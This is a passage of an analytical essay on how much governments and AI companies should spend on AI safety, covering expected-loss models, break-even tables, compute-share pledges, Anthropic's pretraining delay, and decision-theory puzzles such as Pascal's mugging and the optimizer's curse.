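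With η at 1.5 and rapid growth, the same assumption implies that society would give up about 22 percent of its consumption forever to eliminate a one in 10,000 risk of extinction entirely, and 81 percent to eliminate a one in 1,000 risk. Growiec and Prettner do not model how much risk a given sum removes, so their results are evidence that the ceiling on spending is high but do not show whether the next billion dollars would be well spent.

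Slowing AI down can also reduce risk, but it delays AI's benefits. Jones's slides summarise his earlier work on this trade-off. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, a person with logarithmic utility would accept a one-time extinction risk of 33 percent, while a person with risk aversion of 2 or 3 would accept 2 percent or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even the most cautious of these people would accept about 25 percent, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as being killed by AI. A budget that reduces risk mainly by delaying AI should therefore account for the lives that earlier cures would have saved.

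### What a smaller budget would have to achieve

The curve in Jones's model is a guess about how much spending whole years of GDP would reduce the risk. It is a poor guide to the first few billion dollars, which would go to the most promising projects. The break-even risk reduction can be calculated without the curve. If each American paid $100 a year for ten years, the cost per person would be $1,000. Dividing that by $10 million, the value placed on one life, gives 0.0001, so the spending would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.99 percent.

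| Yearly budget, for ten years | Total per American | Cut in extinction risk needed (percentage points) | As a share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.29 | 0.000003 | 0.0003% |
| $1 billion | $29 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| $34 billion | $1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| $100 billion | $2,900 | 0.03 | 3% |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | $9,100 | 0.09 | 9% |

The $10 million in the first row was the US AI Safety Institute's budget in 2024. Estimates collected by Lee in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* put worldwide spending on AI safety at $100 million to $200 million a year. Wider definitions of AI safety put American spending alone at $1 billion to $2 billion. Even spending of $1 billion a year needs to remove only one part in 3,400 of a 1 percent risk to be worth the money.

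A programme costing $10 billion over the decade could easily be worth the money. If it lowered the risk by a hundredth, from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, it would be worth $340 billion to Americans. The argument weakens as the budget grows. In August 2025 Jones called spending $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". That would be true if the money removed 3 percent of the risk, but on his own baseline curve it would remove only about 1.2 percent. Whether it could remove more depends on which projects it funded.

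Spending more could also increase the risk. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's results, noted that people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of increasing it, and feared that a sudden $100 billion a year would do net harm. (The title means that spending is more than a thousand times too low.) Safety research can help developers build more capable systems, and Lashkari doubts that anyone can cleanly separate spending on safety from spending on AI development. If a quarter of a programme's effect raised the risk and three quarters lowered it, the net reduction would be half the total effect, and the programme would need to be twice as productive to break even.

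Spending on AI safety is small compared with other public priorities. Lashkari puts American spending on climate mitigation at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP, and total investment in AI at about 1 percent. One percent of GDP is more than a hundred times even the wider estimate of spending on AI safety. According to *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), Congress and the president were cutting spending on AI risk in the 2026 budgets while maintaining the asteroid defence programme.

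### Asteroids and other countries

Chevalier uses that programme to test whether governments value protection from extinction at $10 million a life. American planetary defence has cost perhaps $3 billion since 2015, including a 2022 mission that successfully changed an asteroid's path. She guesses that the programme halved the risk of an asteroid strike that would destroy the United States, lowering the probability over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. In a population of 340 million, this avoids about 4,100 expected deaths at roughly $750,000 each, compared with the $7.5 million used in Jones's model. If people valued protection from AI at $750,000 a life, every break-even figure in the table above would be more than ten times higher.

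However, the $750,000 is an average cost per life, and a budget depends on the cost of saving the next life. South Holland's dikes also cost far less than the damage they prevented, but that did not mean the Dutch undervalued their property. Chevalier's inference holds only if a second $3 billion would have bought as much safety as the first, which she states as an assumption. That assumption may be reasonable for searching the sky, where half the risk apparently remains, but less reasonable for repeating a successful test mission.

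Her other point is harder to answer. Staying at home during a pandemic mainly protects a country's own people, but preventing an AI catastrophe protects everyone. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay, as most have done with asteroid defense. A government that restrains its own AI companies may even encourage foreign companies to move faster.

The loss from this free-riding varies with the size of the country. At $10 million per life, the United States has about $3.4 quadrillion at stake. The world has about $10 quadrillion, using the vaccine study's average of $1.3 million per life. An American government that cared only about Americans would count about a third of the benefits of its spending, which leaves a strong case for the smaller budgets in the table. A country with a hundredth of the world's total would count only a hundredth of the benefits and would probably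 wait for others to spend.

Most governments care about foreigners to some degree, and foreign aid is evidence of how much. A 2026 extension of Jones's model uses aid budgets to estimate what a country will sacrifice to save foreigners' lives, then counts those lives among the benefits of AI safety. This raises the result of his simple calculation from 1.8 percent of GDP to about 4 percent. If the extension treats the ten years the same way as the original, the corrected figures are 0.18 and 0.4 percent a year. Much aid serves diplomatic purposes, so the estimate has to use only the aid meant to save lives.

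Altruism also makes the test stricter in one respect, because a donor who cares about strangers can help them in other ways. Another commenter on the forum post observed that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, around 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in Jones's model. A government with $1 billion to spend on saving lives anywhere could save about 200,000 people through these charities, if they could absorb the money. To match that, spending the $1 billion on AI safety would have to lower the risk that AI kills all eight billion people by 0.0025 percentage points. An American government that weighed the same $1 billion against its own citizens' consumption would need a cut of only 0.00003 points, about 85 times smaller. Jones asks whether people should give up some consumption for AI safety, whereas a donor who has already decided to give the money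 away has to compare AI safety with the best charities.

### The demand that AI and military budgets match their risks

Lee's open letter asks American policymakers to make spending on AI safety consistent with military spending. The military receives about $800 billion a year and AI safety about $0.1 billion, a ratio of 8,000 to one. Lee argues that a government that spends this way must believe the AI risk is 8,000 times smaller.

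The letter puts the military danger at no more than the equivalent of an 8 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. An AI risk 8,000 times smaller would be 0.001 percent. But in a forecasting tournament, the median estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe from AI were 12 percent among AI experts, 6 percent among experts in other fields and 2.1 percent among superforecasters. Lee also argues that someone who sees even a 0.05 percent chance that further study would convince them the risk is 2 percent must already put it at 0.001 percent or more, since 0.05 percent of 2 percent is 0.001 percent. To hold a lower estimate, they would have to be at least 99.95 percent sure that the experts are wrong.

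That reasoning is valid for beliefs about risk, but budgets need not be proportional to risks. Under the elasticity rule, the ratio of two budgets should match the ratio of the remaining risks only if the elasticities are equal. In a footnote, Lee assumes they are equal, which rules out cases where 10 percent more spending cuts the military risk by 10 percent but the AI risk by only 0.1 percent.

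Equal elasticities are a strange assumption at present budgets. Ten percent more spending is $80 billion for the military and $10 million for AI safety, so the assumption would mean that the $10 million reduces AI risk by the same percentage as the $80 billion reduces the risk the military guards against. On most curves, including Jones's, the elasticity is close to zero when spending is tiny and rises as the programme grows. So one should expect roughly the case that Lee rules out as lopsided.

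Yet that lopsided case would still justify spending more. If an extra $10 million cut a 1 percent risk of extinction by a thousandth of its size, the benefit to Americans would be $34 billion. But the case would not justify a budget in proportion to the risk. With an AI risk of 5 percent against 8 percent for the military, the letter's rule gives $500 billion a year, or about $14,700 per American over ten years. Since the catastrophe would kill one person in ten, the money would have to lower its probability by about 1.5 percentage points to break even, which is nearly a third of the risk. Spending $1 billion a year for ten years would break even if it removed about 1/1,700 of the risk.

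Readers of the letter made similar objections. One replied that the 8,000-fold ratio requires only the belief that military spending is 8,000 times more useful. Another asked what the money would buy, and argued that only "concrete plans translate into a budget". Lee answered that if an enemy built swarms of drones that defeated every known defence, no army would cut its research because it lacked a solution. Lee also argued that an even chance of success is worth at least half as much as a certainty, which is correct for the first dollars spent. Lee suggests spending the money on better security at AI laboratories, grants to researchers, and a reserve to compensate workers and businesses if governments had to shut AI systems down suddenly.

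Only some of those uses have a known price. A government can estimate the cost of a security upgrade or a round of grants, as the vaccine planners did for factories, and judge whether the spending could plausibly meet the break-even figure. For research whose value is unknown, the main question is how much would be lost by guessing wrong. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who sets the share of an AI company's computing power that goes to safety research before knowing how well the research works. In the cases Gan tested, the regulator lost little by committing early rather than waiting to find out, except when the safety research also made the AI more capable. In that case, the regulator could not tell in advance how much would be lost by setting a given share.

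## What an AI company would spend on safety, and what society would want

A company that applies the expected-loss rule to its own accounts counts only its own potential losses, which cannot exceed what it is worth, whereas a government weighing the risks of AI can at least count the lives of its citizens. The policy writer Dean Ball gives the example of a criminal who uses a model from the AI developer Anthropic for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put Anthropic's worth at $800 billion, so lawsuits would bankrupt it long before it had paid for the harm.

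In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) turns Ball's example into a budget. Much of the $800 billion is goodwill, which would vanish after such an event, so Baker sets the company's maximum loss at $400 billion. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected loss is $500 million for society and $40 million for the company.

The company's stake is therefore 12.5 times too small, but its budget may be wrong by much less. Baker assumes that risk falls exponentially with spending, and his results imply that every $20 million divides it by ten. The company would then spend $13.3 million, while society would want $35.2 million. The missing $21.9 million would remove about $100 million of expected damage. (Baker puts society's remaining risk at $122 million after the company has spent its money, but that figure includes the spending. The expected damage alone is $109 million.)

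The table extends the example to other prices of protection. Baker's case is the second row.

| Cost of halving the risk | Company's best budget | Society's best budget | Expected damage left by the company's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | $7.6m | $14.9m | $36m |
| $6m | $13.3m | $35.2m | $109m |
| $30m | zero | $106m | $500m |
| $100m | zero | $179m | $500m |

Once halving the risk costs more than about $28 million, the first dollar the company spends on safety reduces its expected loss by less than a dollar, so the company spends nothing. Ball thought companies had little incentive to prevent catastrophes, which fits the lower rows. Baker replied that they have a substantial incentive, but a smaller one than society needs, which fits the upper rows, though nobody knows which rows describe real safety work.

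Public money may not close the gap, because the company can respond by cutting its own spending. In Baker's case, if a government paid for $10 million of the same work, the company could cut its spending from $13.3 million to $3.3 million, leaving the total unchanged. The total would rise only if the grant exceeded $13.3 million or paid for work the company would never have done.

### Liability, insurance and rivals

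Liability law makes a company count other people's losses, but only up to what it can pay, and only if a court would hold it responsible. Economists call a defendant who cannot pay for the harm "judgment-proof". If Baker's company expected to escape liability half the time, its stake would fall to $20 million and its budget to $7.2 million. For the extinction risks in Jones's calculation, liability would add nothing to a company's stake, because nobody would be left to sue. A company that ran a 1 percent risk of extinction would count an expected loss of $4 billion, compared with $34 trillion for Americans as a whole. Including the lives of its owners and staff would add only $1 billion, even if there were 10,000 of them and each valued avoiding the risk at Jones's $100,000.

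Insurance can raise the cap. Suppose the law required the company to carry $1 trillion of cover, and the insurer based the premium on how safe the company was. The company would have $1.4 trillion at stake, including its own $400 billion, and would spend about $24 million on safety. If the premium were the same whatever precautions the company took, the cover would add no incentive, and it could remove the company's reason to prevent smaller accidents it would otherwise pay for itself. The insurer also has to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and no insurer has close to $5 trillion.

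A regulator can avoid the cap by requiring precautions before any damage occurs. Baker warns that required spending may achieve less. If each dollar were half as effective, society's best budget in his example would rise from $35 million to about $58 million, and the remaining expected damage would double to $17 million.

Competition makes safety work more expensive for an AI company than for society. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei likewise warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in rules that also bind his rivals.

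Suppose every dollar Baker's company spends on safety also costs it two dollars of profit, because customers leave for a competitor while it tests its product. The company would then cut its safety spending from $13.3 million to $3.7 million. Society's best budget would hardly change, since the competitor gains most of the lost profit. A requirement that applied to every developer would remove much of the extra cost. It would also help with the spillovers described for cybersecurity, where one firm's protection benefits others that pay nothing for it.

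### Budgets set as a share of computing power

AI companies and their critics have mostly discussed safety budgets as shares of a company's resources, without factoring in the probability or size of a loss. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to working out, over four years, how to control AI much more capable than people. In May 2024 the leaders of the team doing this work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to the promised amount.

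Even a company that kept such a pledge could end up spending a small share of its compute on safety, because the 20 percent referred to the compute it had at the start. If its compute doubled every year, that amount would be 1.25 percent of the total after four years.

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A fixed share has practical advantages over the expected-loss rule, because it grows with the activity that causes the danger and outsiders can check it without agreeing on the odds of disaster. But it would require the same share from a company training the world's most capable model as from one building spam filters, and it ignores what the extra research would achieve.

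Actual shares in 2026 are much lower, as far as outsiders can tell. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). The compute share therefore understates the effort if safety researchers use fewer chips per person than their colleagues.

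The dollar amount is still large. According to the Anthropic securities filing that Gan cites, the company's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers. If all of that 73 percent had been research, safety compute would have cost about $240 million in the quarter, or roughly $1 billion a year, many times the $13.3 million in Baker's example. Either the company sees a much larger risk than 1 in 10,000, or much of its safety work pays for itself by making models that customers trust.

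Enforcing a share would require audits that do not yet exist. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitoring their models and hiring independent auditors, but it does not require them to spend any set amount of compute on safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload and publish how much compute goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, pacing cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent. They think robust audits could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check a cut from 66 to 20 percent, but the error is as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported.

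### Who should give up the computing power

Gan's model compares taking extra compute for safety from the customers who use a company's AI with taking it from the research that makes the next model more capable. At the start, capability research gets 50 percent of the compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. In the model, a company going at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, and the chance that humans lose control of AI along the way is 75 percent.

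Safety research builds knowledge that lowers all later risk by the same proportion. At the starting share of 5 percent of compute, a month of research removes about 8 percent of the remaining risk. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so returns diminish quickly. Tripling the share to about 15 percent speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

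A regulator then tries to minimize the risk, subject to a limit on what customers lose. In the main case the limit is 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Taking compute from customers evenly over the period raises the safety share to 14.8 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending most of it early lowers the probability to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. More than a third of all compute goes to safety at first, and the share is back at 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Early spending works better because the knowledge gained protects against all later risks, and because customers lose less when the company has less compute and weaker models to offer them.

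If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. The risk added up over the 18 months falls by about 49 percent in both cases, because safety knowledge in Gan's model reduces risk by the same proportion whatever the starting level.

Taking compute for safety from capability research instead of from customers slows progress, so safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each new level of capability, and each unit of compute moved removes 25 percent more risk than a unit taken from customers. But customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when it finishes. If customers could use all of that compute, drawing on research for safety would lose them 68 percent more in services than drawing on their own share, and the compute for safety should come from customers. If they could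 use none of it, drawing on research would lose them 6 percent less, and research should contribute too. The threshold is 63.5 percent of all compute. Research should contribute if customers would end up with less than that after capability research finishes.

That threshold does not depend on the probability of catastrophe. It is 63.5 percent whether the risk at full speed is 75 percent or 5 percent. Expected loss matters for deciding how much service customers should give up in total, which Gan leaves to the regulator.

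As a rough calculation, suppose customers value the company's services at $100 billion a year, so two months' worth is about $17.5 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The policy would then have to cut the risk by 0.35 percentage points to break even. Since it removes about half the risk, it is worth its cost to society if the risk at full speed is above roughly 0.7 percent. For a company that lost $17.5 billion of revenue and counted only its own $400 billion as at stake, the risk would have to be about 9 percent. At Baker's 1 in 10,000, the policy would not be worth it for society or the company.

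### What Gan's numbers rest on

The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from assumptions about how well safety research works. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group also judged that a slower, more careful approach would lower the figure to 40 percent. Gan treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. No experiment has measured that productivity. Gan also assumes the starting shares and a tenfold rise in research speed by the end of the period.

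Gan's tests of a constant 14.5 percent safety share give very different results under other assumptions. The probability of catastrophe falls from 51 to 31 percent if safety research is 50 percent more productive than in the main case. It falls only from 98.6 to 98.1 percent if safety research is weak, carries over poorly to stronger models and also makes them more capable. If the danger continues after capability stops rising, the probability is still above 99 percent under this policy.

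The funding threshold is also sensitive to its inputs, but an auditor could partly observe them. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, a small cut delays it so little that extra safety compute should come from research, however much compute customers could use. An estimated three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. The share of Anthropic's compute spending that did not serve paying customers was at least 62 percent in 2025 and at least 73 percent in early 2026, although that includes free users and internal use. Using the early 2026 figure, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research.

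How quickly the value of extra service to customers declines matters even more. If it declines faster than Gan assumes, the threshold rises above 100 percent and research should always give up the compute. If it declines more slowly, the threshold drops to 43 percent, and customers should give up the compute even if they could never use what is freed. Short-run estimates of how customers respond to prices support the faster decline. Anthropic says that demand for its compute has exceeded what it can supply, and Gan infers that it keeps chips in research that customers would pay to use, partly to stay ahead of rivals. Staying ahead is worth much more to the company than to society.

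### A six-week delay that may buy two or three days

Anthropic has since slowed some of its own capability work. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to work such as alignment, which tries to make a model's aims match its developers' intentions, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

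The AI Futures Project disagrees about how much time a six-week delay in pretraining would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's model puts back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about an hour and a half for each day of delay. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues during the six weeks, so most of the work that leads to those capabilities goes ahead.

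Anthropic is also trying out a measure that looks less expensive but may achieve more, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait has a larger effect than the six-week pretraining delay because it applies to every new model rather than once.

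Under Gan's assumptions, two and a half days of extra learning time would remove about 0.7 percent of the risk, if the slower pace did not itself prolong the danger. With $5 trillion at stake, that is worth roughly $3.5 million if the risk is 1 in 10,000, $350 million if it is 1 percent, and $12 billion if it is 75 percent. Even with the effect of the delay fixed, its value varies by a factor of more than 3,000 depending on the risk.

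Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Neither Lifland's forecast nor Gan's model includes the effect of better security or of 100 engineers changing jobs. These effects could easily matter more than the three days gained, but nobody has published an estimate of their value.

Outsiders would struggle to produce such an estimate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

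A company that does not know how well its safety measures work might base each year's safety budget on that year's expected loss. It would then spend little while its models were weak and much more once they were dangerous. Gan's best policy instead puts the largest share of compute into safety at the start, although three quarters of the risk comes in the second half of the rise in capability.

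## Astronomical stakes and Pascal's mugging

Some philosophers count everyone who could live in the future if humanity survives, as well as the people alive today, which makes the value at risk more than a million times larger. The best-known calculation of this kind is in Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which leaves room for 10^16 future lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) would therefore save 100 million (10^8) lives on average.

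That is his most cautious figure. If humanity spreads through space and future minds run on computers, he estimates a potential of at least 10^52 lives. He argues that even if this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His own inputs give 10^30 lives (10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20), which is ten billion times more. The error doesn't change his conclusion, which is worrying because a method that gives the same answer despite an error that large can justify almost anything.

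Bostrom assumes that a life is worth the same whenever it occurs, and that failing to bring a person into existence is as great a loss as a death. Many people reject the second assumption. For those who accept both, he suggests a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

At the vaccine study's $1.3 million per life, 100 million lives are worth $130 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Used as a budget rule, the multiplication implies that the world should give up a year's entire income for a project that lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. As with the dismal theorem, the expected loss no longer works as a ceiling on spending, although every number here is finite.

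### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this kind of reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people. The number is too large to write out in full, even with one digit on every atom in the known universe, but a few symbols define it. The short definition matters because a common formal version of Occam's razor bases the probability of a hypothesis on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and halves the probability for each extra bit. A few more bits are enough to name a vastly larger number of victims, so the stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Anyone who simply multiplies the two should pay. Yudkowsky was sure that this was wrong but could not say why, and he worried that an AI built to reason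 this way would pay.

Bostrom (2009) retold the story as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he bargains with Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that a chance of eternal reward justifies belief in God. He asks for the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet and offers to return with 20,000 the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that a stranger would bring him 100 livres, but a much smaller chance of seeing 20,000. His reasoning is sound, because a bigger promise is worth no more if its probability falls as fast as its size grows.

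The mugger then claims magic powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected return is 100 happy days for giving up one, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

Bostrom's argument about extinction has the same structure, since an enormous stake outweighs every ordinary consideration however small the probability. But the billion years of habitable Earth is an estimate from astronomy, while the mugger invents his figure and can raise it if the first one fails. It is also unclear whether paying him would help. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, so the two chances should cancel. Another answered that people keep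 their word more often than chance would predict. If that makes the two chances even slightly unequal, a large enough number of victims will still dominate the calculation.

Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 percent, though he adds that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. In his example, only the change that one project makes to this risk is tiny. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk to voting in an election, and says that people misapply the term to any high-stakes case, whatever the probability.

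### Small probabilities and unknowable ones

The comparison with voting is useful because a single vote is a known share of something larger. Suppose a $10 billion programme would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If it consists of 100,000 grants of $100,000, each grant lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point on average. A donor can take that figure as seriously as the estimate for the whole programme. If donors ignored it because it is small, the programme would never be funded.

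Ordinary safety work also involves small probabilities. A rule that lowers every American's yearly risk of death by one in a million saves about 340 people a year, and statisticians can often check whether it did. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can check afterwards that a project lowered its probability by 10^−8. The estimate has to come from knowing how the project works. This is possible for asteroids because astronomers can measure their frequency and paths.

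Without such knowledge, even the direction of the effect is in doubt. Suppose a project will change the risk of extinction by 10^−8, with a 51 percent chance of lowering it and a 49 percent chance of raising it. The expected reduction is 2 × 10^−10, which saves 2 million of Bostrom's future lives on average. If the chances are reversed, the project loses 2 million lives on average, so a shift of two percentage points in an opinion that nobody can test turns one of the best projects in history, by this measure, into one of the worst.

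Bostrom makes a related point about estimates of the risk itself. Suppose scientists put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a crucial mistake, and in those cases the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake. Bostrom rightly argues from this that very low estimates of risk are unsafe to rely on. But the same doubt applies to an estimate that a project will do a very small amount of good, because a mistake there could equally mean that the project does harm.

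### Shrinking wild estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, argued that donors should combine a rough estimate with what they already had reason to believe. He gave the example of a website that ranks beers after adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average for all beers, to each beer's real reviews. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

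For the value of a donation, Karnofsky uses bell curves. Suppose that the donor's prior belief, the one held before seeing the estimate, has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. An estimate X arrives, with an error whose standard deviation is s. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote up the mathematics for GiveWell. The two sources of information get weights in inverse proportion to their variances, so the adjusted value is

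X/(1 + s²).

The table shows what happens to an estimate of 10, which is ten standard deviations better than a typical action.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

In the mugger's case, the error s is about as large as the claim X, so the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Larger threats therefore count for less, and a donor who uses the formula keeps the money.

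However, the result depends on the normal prior, which makes extreme values almost impossible. A commenter on *Maximizing Cost-Effectiveness via Critical Inquiry* objected that such a prior would all but rule out things that have happened, such as the eradication of smallpox. A project ten times as good as one at the 90th percentile would lie 12.8 standard deviations from the mean, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^37. Vaccination appears to be many times better than that, so a prior that rules it out cannot show that work on extinction is a poor investment.

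GiveWell notes that the same formula can be applied to logarithms, which leaves much more room for extreme values. Suppose that someone expects a $1 billion project to cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. By Bostrom's count, it would save 100 million lives at $10 each, which is 1/500 of the $5,000 per life quoted for the best health charities. If the prior is that such projects are about as good as those charities, give or take a factor of ten, and the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, then on a base-10 logarithmic scale the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has one of 3. The adjustment therefore keeps a tenth of the logarithm of 500, and the project looks about 1.9 times as good as the charities. If the estimate were uncertain only by a factor of ten, the project would look 22 times as good.

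This version gives more sensible answers for real projects but weaker protection against the mugger. If the uncertainty stays at a factor of 1,000, a claim of 10^30 shrinks only to 1,000. The mugger can therefore still win by naming a larger number, unless the donor becomes less certain as the claims grow.

Neither version specifies which prior to use. Karnofsky recalled that the beer site once used more imaginary reviews, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it reduced the number. For charities, nobody knows the average to shrink towards, or even which group of charities to average. He thought the adjustment was usually too hard to make formally, and trusted his intuitions against unadjusted estimates more than his formula. His practical objection may be stronger. A donor who always follows the highest estimate has no reason to pay for a sceptical investigation of it, and charities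 have a reason to withhold disappointing details.

### Why the winner is probably overestimated

Choosing the highest estimate introduces a further error, even if every estimate is right on average. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three options that are all worth zero, with estimates that have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations, as Muehlhauser reports in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. According to Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), donors who choose between causes informally face the same problem, since they are still looking for the best of several uncertain options.

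The curse favours projects with less reliable estimates. Suppose that 20 projects are all truly worth 1. Ten have estimates with an error of 0.1, and the other ten, which are more speculative, have an error of 3. One of the speculative projects will almost always have the highest estimate, which will average about 5.6. A donor who ranked the projects by these estimates would pass over ten projects with reliable estimates for one that is no better.

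The distortion is much larger when estimates are uncertain by orders of magnitude, as they are for extinction. If 30 projects are equally good and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 100, the project with the highest estimate will look roughly 12,000 times better than it is. A project that appears to save 100 million lives would then save about 8,000. Muehlhauser's remedy, like Karnofsky's, is to shrink each estimate towards a prior before ranking, and it has the same problem of which prior to use. The optimizer's curse also gives no reason to doubt a project that someone assessed on its own rather than picked from a long list.

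### Limits on value and thresholds for probability

Other replies keep the estimates but change how outcomes are valued. One puts an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, so that promises of more lives eventually add almost nothing. Another ignores outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this approach in 2019 under the name Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a 1714 letter.

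Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) shows a drawback of such replies. In its story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1 percent, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and dies that night.

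Anyone who wants to avoid this has to refuse one of the swaps, however much it offers, or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it sometimes implies that no increase in a payoff, however large, is worth a slight fall in its probability. They call a theory reckless if it implies that any certain good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. Every theory is timid or reckless, or it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

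Timid theories, which limit value, have strange implications even for bets with ordinary probabilities. Suppose that 10^10 years of happy life is already very close to the limit, and someone must choose between two bets on a coin toss. The first pays 10^10 years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second pays 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Under such a theory, the extra years add almost no value, so the person should choose the first bet to avoid the risk of an extra second of misery.

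A limit also makes the value of saving people today depend on how much good exists elsewhere. If events in distant galaxies had already brought the universe close to the limit, ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly matter. Even with a limit, a long shot can sometimes be the better choice. In a utopia with a happy recorded past, an action that helps a few people only if historians have hidden a terrible history, which is unlikely, may be better than one that helps everyone if the records are true.

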